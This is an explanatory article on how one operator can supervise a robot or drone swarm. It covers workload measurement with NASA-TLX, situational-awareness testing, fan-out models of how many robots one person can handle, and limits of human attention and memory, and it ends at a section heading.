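# How one person controls a swarm of robots: operator limits, muscle and brain interfaces, and shared situational awareness

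## What it means for one person to control a swarm

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves, so a person can direct the group instead of steering each robot. The robots may be drones, ground vehicles or boats. Research on how people direct and monitor swarms is called human–swarm interaction.

Much of the current interest in having one person control a swarm comes from a staffing problem: drones need crews on the ground. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. In October 2025, a drone ambush by the US Army's 101st Airborne Division took four soldiers: one to fly, one to stand guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up antennas. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of that division called this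 "the wrong math" in Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand 'commander's intent'* (2025), and wanted to fly drones "by command, not by pilot".

The aim is for one person to control many machines, and a few small swarms in Ukraine already work this way. *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), an opinion piece by Richard Drake for the British defence institute RUSI, describes what the operator would still do. The operator would set objectives and constraints, such as an area to search or a track to investigate, authorise any attack, and reassign the group as the mission changes. Software would handle navigation and keep the machines out of each other's way.

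### Steering and supervising

Suppose one person has to search a town for injured people after an earthquake, using 50 small drones. The operator could steer one drone continuously through its camera view, which is called teleoperation, but the other 49 would have to wait. Under supervisory control, the operator instead sets a goal, for instance by drawing a boundary around the old town on a map, and the drones carry it out themselves. They take off, divide up the streets, avoid collisions and send back what they find. The operator steps in when something goes wrong or the priorities change.

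One system can offer both. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset display for inspecting buildings with a fleet of drones. The pilot can steer one drone by hand, edit a drone's route or leave the whole fleet on automatic. While the pilot steers one drone, the rest keep flying automatically.

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of the field, distinguishes swarms from other multi-robot systems by their coordination through local rules. Each robot responds to its own state, its surroundings and its neighbours, and the behaviour of the whole emerges from those responses. A flock, for example, needs only three rules: keep clear of your neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to the middle of them. Fifty drones that each searched their own block, with no contact between them, would be a multi-robot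 system but not a swarm. Journalists and armies use the word more loosely. The simplest swarms that The Straits Times describes are weapons that do no more than avoid all attacking the same target.

With independent robots, each added robot adds to the operator's work. With a swarm, the operator can command any number of robots by drawing a single region on a map, provided that the robots can avoid collisions by themselves. The operator loses some of this advantage when they have to split the swarm and give each part its own orders.

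The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a ten-point scale of levels of automation, from 1, where the human controls everything, to 10, where the machine is fully autonomous. Kolling and colleagues put human–swarm systems at 7 or above. In the usual wording of the scale, a machine at level 7 acts without waiting for approval and informs the person afterwards.

A single number is a crude description, though, because the level of automation can differ between parts of the same mission. In the town search, the drones might choose their own routes and spacing without human involvement, while the operator approves every decision to send in a rescue team. Designers therefore often rate the automation of four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out.

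### Once round the control loop

Supervisory control runs in a loop, and each step can fail in a different way. The drones report, a display summarises the reports, the operator notices something, decides what to do and sends a command, and the drones carry it out and report again.

Kolling and colleagues identify delay, limited bandwidth, and asynchrony as practical problems with the communication link to a distant swarm. Asynchrony means that reports from different robots describe different moments. They judge all three problems to be worse in swarms than in other robot systems. The swarm can also fragment. For example, a dozen drones behind a hill might lose contact with the rest, while the operator's map still shows where they were a minute ago.

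Sending an operator more data does not always help. In one experiment that the survey reviews, people guided a swarm in a foraging task using one of three kinds of data: the position of one robot at a time, the swarm's centre and average heading, or the position of every robot. Performance with the centre and heading was statistically indistinguishable from performance with every position. That result concerns moving the group as a whole, and an average will not help an operator find one drone with a broken camera.

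The display must also fit 50 reports into something one person can take in. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still need access to single robots to diagnose faults. Showing everything adds work too, because many interfaces spread a fleet over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps. Xu and colleagues note that the operator must then mentally rotate one view to match another before giving a steering command.

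Noticing a change is hard even when the display shows everything. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of a simulated flock crossing a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished, and at the end the viewer had to say which of four colours it had been. Sixteen participants saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the flock size changed by no more than two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16.

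Small changes in flock size made little difference to accuracy. Viewers did worse with a flock that had just grown by eight drones than with an unchanged flock of the same size, and better with one that had just shrunk by eight. Hunt and colleagues say that on a real mission, software could often flag a lost drone automatically. Their test measures how well a person keeps track of many moving things, which is only part of the operator's job.

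To choose a command, an operator needs some sense of what the swarm will do next. In another study from the 2015 survey, people chose whether to order a swarm to disperse or gather, based on which would cover more of an area full of obstacles. Over 50 trials, their choices improved from 60% correct to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. So people can learn how a swarm behaves, but it takes practice.

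The command then travels back over the same imperfect link and may reach only part of the swarm. It can also come too early, because a swarm that is still settling into one formation will sometimes reach the next one sooner if the operator waits. The operator may also be wrong about which mode a drone is in, which human-factors researchers call mode error. A drone that seems to be under manual control may then fly off on its automatic route.

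Execution can go wrong because local rules can spread one robot's error to others. The Straits Times reports that Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one is missing, the orange drone takes over its target. But a drone that has only lost sight of the one ahead may also take over that drone's target, and the drones behind it may then move up too. The operator learns of this only from the next round of reports.

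### Workload and how researchers measure it

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's mental and physical capacity. Operators cannot keep up when their workload is too high, but when it is too low they stop paying attention and then intervene late when the automation needs help. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Designers should therefore not aim for the least possible workload.

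The usual way to measure workload is to ask. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire, and NASA now calls it the "gold standard" for subjective workload. It has six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, remembering, looking and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and so on
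- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
- effort: how hard the person had to work to reach that level of performance
- performance: how successful the person felt, from good to poor
- frustration: how insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt

The person marks each scale on a line of 20 intervals, which gives a rating *r* between 0 and 100. Performance runs from good on the left to poor on the right, so that a high number always means more load. NASA's manual warns that this order has confused some people. Then come the weights. The six scales form 15 possible pairs, and for each pair the person picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*. The overall score is

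(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅ + w₆r₆) / 15

Suppose the operator of the town search rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), temporal demand 70 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), frustration 40 (weight 2), performance 30 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted ratings add up to 970, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 65. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 48, because the low physical demand would count as much as the high mental demand.

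Researchers can save time by leaving out the 15 comparisons and averaging the ratings. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping the comparisons because the full version offers more insight and places a reasonable burden on participants. It adds that a compact form of the comparisons would reduce that burden.

Operators normally give the ratings after the task or a part of it, and the delay seems to do little harm to accuracy. The manual cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation in which ratings people gave later, while watching a replay, correlated highly with those they had given at the time. But a display that simplifies itself when the operator is overloaded has to detect the overload as it happens. Hunt and colleagues give this as the reason researchers have turned to measurements of the body.

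Hunt and colleagues' clips also suggest that workload depends on how the flock's size has just changed. Viewers rated workload from 1 to 7 after each clip. A flock that had just lost two drones generally felt as demanding as an unchanged flock of the same size, or more so, while one that had just gained two felt equally demanding or less so. The difference disappeared when the size changed by eight or more drones. These effects are modest, and the researchers read them from plotted averages without significance tests. If they hold up, the number of drones alone will not predict how much workload an operator feels.

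### Situational awareness and the freeze test

An operator may feel relaxed because the search is going well or because they have missed a problem. A workload score does not distinguish these cases, so researchers use situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed this three-level model. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on situational awareness.

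In the town search, level 1 is seeing that drone 31 has stopped and that its battery is low. Level 2 is understanding that drone 31 was the only one covering the street by the school, so no drone is searching there now. Level 3 is foreseeing that drone 31 will fly home within a few minutes and that the street will stay uncovered unless another drone takes over. Many alarms give an operator level 1 without level 2.

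Endsley also devised the most common test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions about all three levels, such as which drones are low on battery, which district is behind schedule and which drone will have to turn back next. The experimenter then scores the answers against the state of the simulation when it was frozen.

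Researchers disagree about how well the scores predict performance. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) collected correlations of 0.66 with performance on a military planning task (20 people) and 0.44 with avoiding crashes in a driving simulator (190 people). They also found studies of missile control and of control-room operators with no significant correlation. They object that memory fades while people answer, that pausing the task for questions may alter how people perform afterwards, that people use practised skills partly without conscious knowledge, and that a few freezes miss what happens between them. The evidence on whether the freezes affect performance is mixed. Endsley found only minor effects, but a later driving study found that they made performance worse.

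For swarms, the most serious of their objections is that SAGAT blanks the screen before questioning the operator. With a good map, the operator can look up where drone 31 is and shouldn't have to memorise 50 positions. Blanking the map removes that help, so a better display can produce a lower score. This happened in a study of planning by separated teams, where SAGAT scores fell as the teams moved from voice alone to richer media. A designer who trusted those scores would have kept only the voice link. The problem is smaller for questions about gaps in the search or the next likely failure than for questions about positions.

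As an alternative, de Winter and colleagues tracked where people look. They had 86 people watch six dials for about ten minutes and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, with a freeze every 90 seconds. The share of crossings during which a person glanced at the right dial correlated at 0.78 with that person's detection rate, while the freeze scores correlated only weakly with it. The task somewhat favored eye tracking, since it consisted mostly of looking at the right dial. Eye tracking would be less informative for an operator who looks at drone 31 but fails to see why it matters.

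SAGAT is still in use. In 2026, Xu and colleagues applied it to six professional pilots who supervised up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots kept their situational awareness with 5 to 10 drones. With more, they tended to stop following the fleet and wait for exceptions. Six pilots on one inspection task are too few to establish a general limit, but the change of strategy matters because an operator who only responds to alerts depends on the software to detect every important event.

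### Four separate questions

Controlling a swarm raises four questions. The first is how many robots one operator can direct before performance drops. For independent robots, researchers calculate this number, called fan-out, from how much time each robot needs and how long it can go without attention. The second is which commands and displays would raise the number. The third is what signals from the operator's muscles and brain can add, either as deliberate commands or as a running measure of workload. The fourth is what changes when several operators share one swarm and may have different ideas about which streets the drones have already searched. Progress on one question doesn't necessarily help with the others. For example, a single command that sends all 50 drones into the old town saves the operator 49 actions but doesn't help them notice that drone 31 never arrived.

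## How many robots one operator can handle: the fan-out model

Fan-out (FO) is the number of independent robots one operator can direct. Researchers calculate it from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to understand one robot's problem and give it a command.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each drone in the town search can work alone for 300 seconds, and that the operator then needs 30 seconds to look at its situation and send it to a new street. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 300 seconds before it needs them again. That is enough time for ten other drones at 30 seconds each, and the first drone makes 11:

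FO = NT / IT + 1 = 300 / 30 + 1 = 11

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the formula this way. With a twelfth drone, the operator would need 330 seconds to attend to the other 11, but each drone can work alone for only 300 seconds, so every drone would stand idle for 30 seconds each round.

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich derived the same formula from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, IT / (IT + NT). In the example, that share is 30/330, or one eleventh, so 11 drones take all of the operator's time. If the operator steers a robot continuously, its neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to 1.

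Fan-out depends on the lowest robot performance the designer will accept. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide a simulated robot through mazes, and distracted them from it for set periods with a second robot and arithmetic problems. After 30 seconds alone in a moderately complex maze, a robot following a list of waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity. A robot that needed a joystick, or a new instruction at every junction, had dropped to zero or close to it. If 40% is acceptable, the waypoint robot has a neglect time of 30 seconds. Requiring more than 40% from the same robot shortens its neglect time and therefore reduces fan-out.

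Crandall and colleagues also extended the idea to mixed teams. Under their test, a team is feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose a ground robot joins the town search and gets stuck after 60 seconds without attention. At 30 seconds per interaction, the operator has time for only two drones before the ground robot needs help again, even though the drones could wait for 300 seconds. The test is stricter than necessary, because an operator who went back to the ground robot after every second drone could look after seven drones.

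### From neglect time to activity time

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These neglect times were much longer than the ones they saw when people used the robots.

Videotapes showed several reasons. Operators redirected a robot as soon as they saw it heading for a dead end, long before it stopped. They often did not trust a robot to get around small obstacles, so they gave it short, safe goals. They also watched robots that were working perfectly well, which kept them from doing anything else.

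Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their formula is

FO = AT / IT

The two formulas are closely related. If O is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working, then

AT = O × IT + NT

A car keeps moving while the driver steers it, so O is 1. Activity time is then IT + NT, and both formulas give the same fan-out. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and AT / IT comes out one lower. If each drone in the town search hovers idly while the operator attends to it, AT / IT gives 10 instead of 11, because it doesn't count the drone that has stopped searching.

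Interaction time is even harder to measure, because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts:

- monitoring and selection: reviewing all the robots and deciding which one needs attention next
- context switching: getting back into that robot's goals and problems
- problem solving: analysing the problem and planning what the robot should do
- command expression: using the mouse or another device to tell the robot

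Ordinary desktop software generally involves only problem solving and command expression. Controlling several robots adds monitoring and context switching, which should take longer as the team grows. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses the same interaction time for every team size.

Timing the operator's mouse movements would measure only command expression, which Olsen and Wood found to be a minor part of total interaction time. They therefore measured fan-out (FO) and activity time (AT) and calculated interaction time as AT / FO. They call the result "interaction effort" because they do not claim it is an exact time.

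Fan-out can be measured directly by giving people more and more robots until results stop improving, but this takes many runs at every team size. As a shortcut, Olsen and Wood gave each person far more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average.

### The maze races

The experiment used three types of robot that differed in intelligence but had the same controls, with operators dragging a marker to show a robot where to go. The simple robot headed straight for the marker and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot bounced off obstacles and kept going as long as it could get closer to the marker. The planning robot detected obstacles within a certain radius and planned a path around them. If the formula is right, smarter robots should have longer activity times and higher fan-out, while interaction effort stays the same.

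The first trials were limited by task saturation, where the task has no use for more robots even though the operator could direct them. Olsen and Wood had started all the robots in one corner of the maze. Only a few could work at the edge of the explored area, and people concentrated on those instead of bringing up the others. Spreading the robots around the outside of the maze solved this. Saturation also came early when people could see the whole maze from the start, because reaching a visible target takes less work than searching for a hidden one. The later trials therefore hid every area that no robot had visited. Even then, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run as the targets ran out. A low measured fan-out can therefore result from the task rather than from the operator's limits.

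Another problem was that some of the paid students did not try to be quick. Olsen and Wood then held races with cash prizes, in which eight people at identical workstations competed on the same mazes. Fan-out became higher and more uniform.

In the first set of races, each of the eight people ran eight mazes, for a total of 64 runs. They had 18 robots to find ten targets, and obstacles filled 35% of the maze. A second set used fewer obstacles (22%). A third went back to 35% but cut the display from 1600 × 1200 pixels to 800 × 600, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

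| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort | Fan-out, small display | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 | 3.97 | 3.63 |

In the first set, fan-out was more than three times as high for the planning robot as for the simple one, while interaction effort hardly changed. With fewer obstacles, the planning robot reached a fan-out of 9.09. The smaller display raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%, as expected from a worse interface. These results support the formula and suggest that designers can use interaction effort to compare two interfaces without directly measuring how long operators spend thinking.

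This measure is imprecise, though. In the mazes with fewer obstacles, interaction effort ranged from 2.69 to 3.38 across robots that all had the same controls. That difference, about 26%, was not statistically significant, but it was as large as the effect of the smaller display on two of the three robots. A designer who saw a change of that size in a single test could not be sure the interface had caused it.

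With the small display, the simple robot also needed significantly more effort than the other two, which the formula does not predict. At a fan-out of 1.12, people were almost fully occupied with one robot. Olsen and Wood observed that they spent their time entering commands and did little planning.

A fourth set of races varied the robots' speed. A slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so the operator can leave it alone for longer. Bouncing robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the lowest speed and 1.62 at five times that speed. But 1.62 robots at five times the speed cover nearly twice as much ground as 4.44 slow ones, so a higher fan-out is useful only if the robots also get more done. Olsen and Goodrich had already warned that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without getting it to the target any sooner.

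Interaction effort for the bouncing robots fell from 3.51 to about 2.5 as speed increased and fan-out decreased. Olsen and Wood take this as a sign that people spend less time on monitoring and context switching when fewer robots are active. For the planning robot, effort did not rise with fan-out, even at 9.09, perhaps because the robot took over some of the problem solving. All of these robots were simulated and never crashed. Because real robots do crash, Olsen and Wood expected people to trust them less and step in sooner.

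### Robots that wait

Both formulas assume that the operator turns to each robot at the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added wait time (WT), which is how long a robot that needs attention goes without it:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait in a queue while the operator is busy with another one, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs attention. It also waits while the operator decides what to do, but Cummings and Mitchell count that wait as part of interaction time.

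In the town search, an average wait of 30 seconds for the operator's attention cuts fan-out from 11 to 300 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 6. To get back to 11 without shortening the wait, engineers would have to double the neglect time to 600 seconds or reduce the interaction time to zero.

To measure how long vehicles wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Most had military or piloting experience, but none had flown drones operationally. The aircraft flew their routes automatically. The operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened, answered questions from a commander and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, a quiet one with seven changes of plan and a busy one with 13.

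Three people used each of four levels of automation. The "manual" version listed targets and times in a table. The "passive" version showed the same information as a coloured timeline. The "active" version added software that highlighted future periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once and recommended changes such as moving a target's deadline. The "superactive" version used the plain timeline but armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

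Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while those caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, with a wide spread. Typically, the operator forgot to arm and fire, leaving an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to turn it away. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busy session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. It fell by 36% even in the superactive version, which armed and fired by itself.

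The active version, meant to spare operators from overload, did worst. Each recommendation removed one scheduling conflict but sometimes created another. Operators with nothing urgent to do fixated on these predicted conflicts, kept asking for deadlines to be moved, and missed aircraft that needed immediate attention. Several large queues formed late in the busy session, and by then these operators no longer effectively controlled their four aircraft. Unlike the original formula, the one with wait time reflects this.

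The ranking of the four versions is less certain than the importance of waiting, because with three people per version, one unusual operator could change an average a good deal. The versions did not differ significantly overall in unnoticed waits, although the active version was significantly worse than the superactive one in the busy session. The software also counted a problem as unnoticed if the operator was doing nothing else at the time, so someone who sat and thought about the problem without touching the mouse would probably have been counted as unaware of it.

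Wait time also depends on the number of robots, because queues grow as robots are added. The waits in this experiment came from a team of four, so we can't assume they hold for a team of 11. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as a more cautious upper limit.

### Predicting the limit from one team

A useful model would let a designer predict how many robots people could handle by watching them work with a few. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether the formulas could make such predictions. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect objects from an unfamiliar maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a camera image. Any robot still in the maze when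 time ran out was lost.

People collected more objects as the number of robots increased to six, but no more beyond that. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the observed fan-out at four to six, with the best number depending on how heavily a lost robot counts relative to a collected object.

The measurements fall into three classes. Interaction efficiency covers what happens while the operator deals with a robot, and neglect efficiency covers what the robot does when left alone. Attention allocation efficiency covers how well the operator divides their time among the robots, for example how often they choose the right one to help next.

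Interaction time was only about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. The share of right choices fell as the team grew. Neglect time changed most, and was much longer in larger teams even though the robots and the task were the same. People with two robots had time to spare, so they kept adjusting routes and interrupted robots that would have carried on without them. People with eight left each robot alone until it arrived, and also sent the robots deeper into the maze.

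As a result, the formula NT / IT + 1 predicted a higher fan-out each time the measurements came from a larger team. The prediction fell between four and six only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight, so a designer would have had to test a team at or above the limit to predict the limit. Olsen and Wood's method of counting active robots had the same weakness and gave about four for the team of eight.

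When the formula included wait time, its predictions were fairly consistent across teams but too low. Crandall and colleagues' 2005 method, which uses curves of how a robot's performance changes with and without attention, predicted three robots when applied to most teams and five when applied to the team of six. None of the four methods consistently predicted the observed range.

Crandall and Cummings then tried a simulation that also modelled how people chose which robot to help and how long they took to choose. Its estimates were slightly pessimistic but followed the real results reasonably well. They were less reliable when the simulation extrapolated a long way, especially from two robots to much larger teams.

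### Robots that can do each other's work

The formulas also assume that the robots are identical and independent. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and the performance of one does not depend on another's. They tested a case where this is only partly true, since any robot in a team of three could collect any of nine goals in a maze. They measured how well single robots performed when neglected, used the results to predict how quickly the teams would find the goals, and then had 24 new people operate such teams.

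The predictions were close in easy mazes. In harder mazes, teams made up wholly or mostly of robots that needed an instruction at every junction finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had parked the robots in different parts of the maze, waited for goals to appear, and ignored any robot that had no goal nearby. The formula doesn't account for this strategy because it assumes that every robot has its own work and needs a share of the operator's attention.

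The operator's job can also get harder when robots depend on each other. According to *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, the work grows faster than the number of robots when the operator has to coordinate them. The limit may not appear when robots take commands as a group. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an online study of large swarms of simple robots, found some tasks in which performance did not level off as the swarm grew.

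The model also assumes an ideal operator who moves from robot to robot in sequence and never has to deal with a false alarm, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*. In the town search, a drone that wrongly reported a fault every 150 seconds would need attention twice as often. If each check took the full 30 seconds, fan-out would drop from 11 to 6, even though the drones could search as well as before.

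### Separating the robot from the operator's trust in it

Neglect time depends on both what the robot can do and what the operator chooses to do. Olsen and Wood saw this when people redirected robots early, and Crandall and Cummings saw it when people with small teams kept interfering. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits neglect time into how long the robot can operate by itself and how long the operator thinks it can.

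The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, called potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the robot's ability and the operator's estimate of it grows. A drone in the town search may be able to work alone for 300 seconds. If the operator expects trouble after 120 seconds and checks it then, the original formula gives 120 / 30 + 1 = 5 drones instead of 11. Better search software would not help this operator until they learned to trust it. An operator who instead expects the drone to last 600 seconds may leave it idle for five minutes before checking it.

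In their experiment, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, which both overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement in a second kind of task, with more uncertain surroundings and robot behaviour. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of West Florida, Perkins reports three experiments with the same outcome and extends the model to commands for whole groups. Such commands allow larger teams but make it harder to observe and direct individual robots.

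In the new model, actual fan-out cannot exceed potential fan-out. The older formulas have no upper limit, and small timing errors can greatly inflate their estimates. If an experimenter records a 30-second interaction as 10 seconds, the estimate in the example rises from 11 drones to 31.

The case for separating ability from trust is strong, because three research efforts over two decades ran into the same problem. The claim that older models are too optimistic doesn't always hold. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, the formula with wait time gave an estimate that was too low, and the original formula's estimate was either too low or about right, depending on which team supplied the measurements. So far, only Perkins and close collaborators have tested the new model, so other researchers still need to test it with other robots.

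### The formula in current use

Despite these problems, engineers still use the simple ratio for first estimates. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, considers one person who teleoperates a practising robot when it needs help. In measured runs of about 17 to 41 minutes, a single robot needed between 21 and 45 seconds of help, depending on the task. At those rates, ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time. At face value, that person could look after more than 30 robots even on the most demanding of the four tasks. However, the study did not run ten robots, and it notes that an average does not limit how many robots need help at once or how long they wait.

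Xu and colleagues used AT / IT to choose the fleet sizes for their six-pilot test of the headset display. They counted three kinds of interaction. Sending a recharged drone back up took about 5 seconds, redirecting one to another part of a building took 51, and taking over by hand after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took 38. Weighted by how often each kind happened, the average interaction lasted 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed one about every 263 seconds, which gives a ratio of 10.6 drones.

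Ten drones would keep a pilot busy about 94% of the time, well above the 70% at which earlier studies found that performance suffers. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 drones an upper bound. In real flights, they expect delays, poor video and higher risks to lengthen the interactions and shorten the time between them.

They then tried fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. Each drone inspected an average of 39.6 points on the buildings in the fleet of 5, 38.2 in the fleet of 10 and 32.1 in the fleet of 15. The fleets covered about 198, 382 and 482 points in total, so output was still rising at 15 drones, well past the calculated limit. But the pilots already knew less about what the drones were doing when the fleet grew to 10. Their average score on questions about the drones' status, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15.

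The pilots could handle at least 15 drones if output is the only measure, but a safety officer who cared about the status questions might set the limit at five. The pilots may not have caused the lower output per drone in the largest fleet. The 15 drones covered about 90% of the buildings' 532 points in seven minutes, so some may have run short of surfaces to inspect.

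## Limits of attention, memory and response time

The fan-out formulas represent the operator with a few durations, such as the 30 seconds it takes to send a drone to a new street. Those durations depend on how much a person can watch, remember and decide at once. Psychologists have measured these limits for decades, mostly with simple on-screen tasks. Some limits matter far more to a swarm operator than others.

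### Following moving objects

The standard test of how many moving objects a person can follow comes from *Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988). Seven students looked at ten identical white crosses, one to five of which flashed at the start to mark them as targets. All ten then moved about at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle. Now and then a cross turned into a solid square for less than a tenth of a second, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target. They could recognise a target only by following it from the start. With five targets, the students responded correctly 85.6% of the time, though individual error rates ranged from 6% to 28%.

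In another experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which a person who checked the targets one after another would score at most about 40%. Participants scored 87%, which suggests that people follow several objects at once.

People can follow eight or nine slow objects at once but perhaps only one fast one, according to *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (Adamian, Akalan and Andersen, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, 17 people tracked four of eight discs for four seconds. They picked out all four in 97% of trials at the lowest speed, 90% at the middle speed and 82% at the highest. Brain recordings showed a stronger response to the tracked discs than to the others, and this difference did not shrink as the discs sped up. In earlier work by the same laboratory, it shrank as people tracked more discs. Adding a drone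 therefore seems to take attention away from the others, while a drone that speeds up seems to need more attention but not get it.

Following a drone is harder if the operator must also remember which one it is. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* (Jiang, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) says that viewers can usually follow three or four objects at once, but only one or two if they must remember which is which. Labels on a map help because the operator can look up a drone's number, but each look takes time.

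Judging the group as a whole is much easier. People can see the average direction or speed of a large set of objects at a glance, however many there are. They can also notice a change in the number of objects, but only if it changes by at least about 10% to 15%. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a viewer who notices an increase from 20 objects to 25 but not from 20 to 21. In a swarm of 50, an operator might notice the loss of five to eight drones but would probably miss the loss of one, unless it was among the few they were following.

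These are averages, mostly from students. *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* mentions radar operators as an example of people who track better than most. *Attune* (2026) describes a tool that records where operators look and then asks them what drew their attention. It found that gaze patterns differed among people watching the same kind of robot display.

### Memory and interruptions

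Working memory is what a person can hold in mind for a few seconds while using it. In a test that Steven Luck and Edward Vogel made standard in 1997, people see some coloured squares for a tenth of a second and, after a blank of about a second, say whether one has changed. They make few mistakes with up to three or four squares and more with each additional square. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) finds abundant evidence for the same limit with other simple visual items. Psychologists still dispute whether the capacity is four units or seven, both far below the size of a 50-robot swarm, and what counts as a unit (Morra, Patella and Muscella, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, 2024).

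A map saves the operator from having to remember where each drone is, but it usually doesn't show what the operator planned to do next. In the town search, the operator may want to send drone 12 back to the market once the smoke clears, keep drone 20 away from the river until it has a fresh battery, and check whether the person that drone 31 filmed was moving. With two more plans like these to remember, the operator is likely to forget one.

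People often forget to return to an interrupted task, and when they do return, they are slower and make more errors, according to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (2023). Researchers measure the delay as the resumption lag, the time from the last action in the interrupting task to the first action back in the original one. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), an interruption slowed people's next step in a simple task by 485 to 639 milliseconds, depending on when the interruption came. The length of the interruption made no significant difference.

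A half-second delay hardly affects a drone that can search alone for five minutes, but that delay was measured on simple, well-defined steps. Operators may take much longer to refamiliarize themselves with a drone's goals and problems, and nobody has a good measurement of how long. In Cummings and Mitchell's four-aircraft experiment, operators took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting an aircraft to sending it a solution. The software recorded every mouse movement but could not show when the operator understood the situation again and started on the problem.

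A study for NASA, *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, 2023), gives indirect evidence that reorientation adds to workload. It used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones over San Diego. When a no-fly zone appeared, the pilots had to reroute two or four drones around it. The researchers tried to predict from the pilots' actions whether their workload ratings would be above or below the median. The best models were right 64% to 76% of the time, and all of them used the time the pilot took to send the first new route. The researchers take this time to reflect reorientation, but it also includes planning the route and, because of pandemic rules, dictating it to a researcher who worked the controls.

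### Choosing a response

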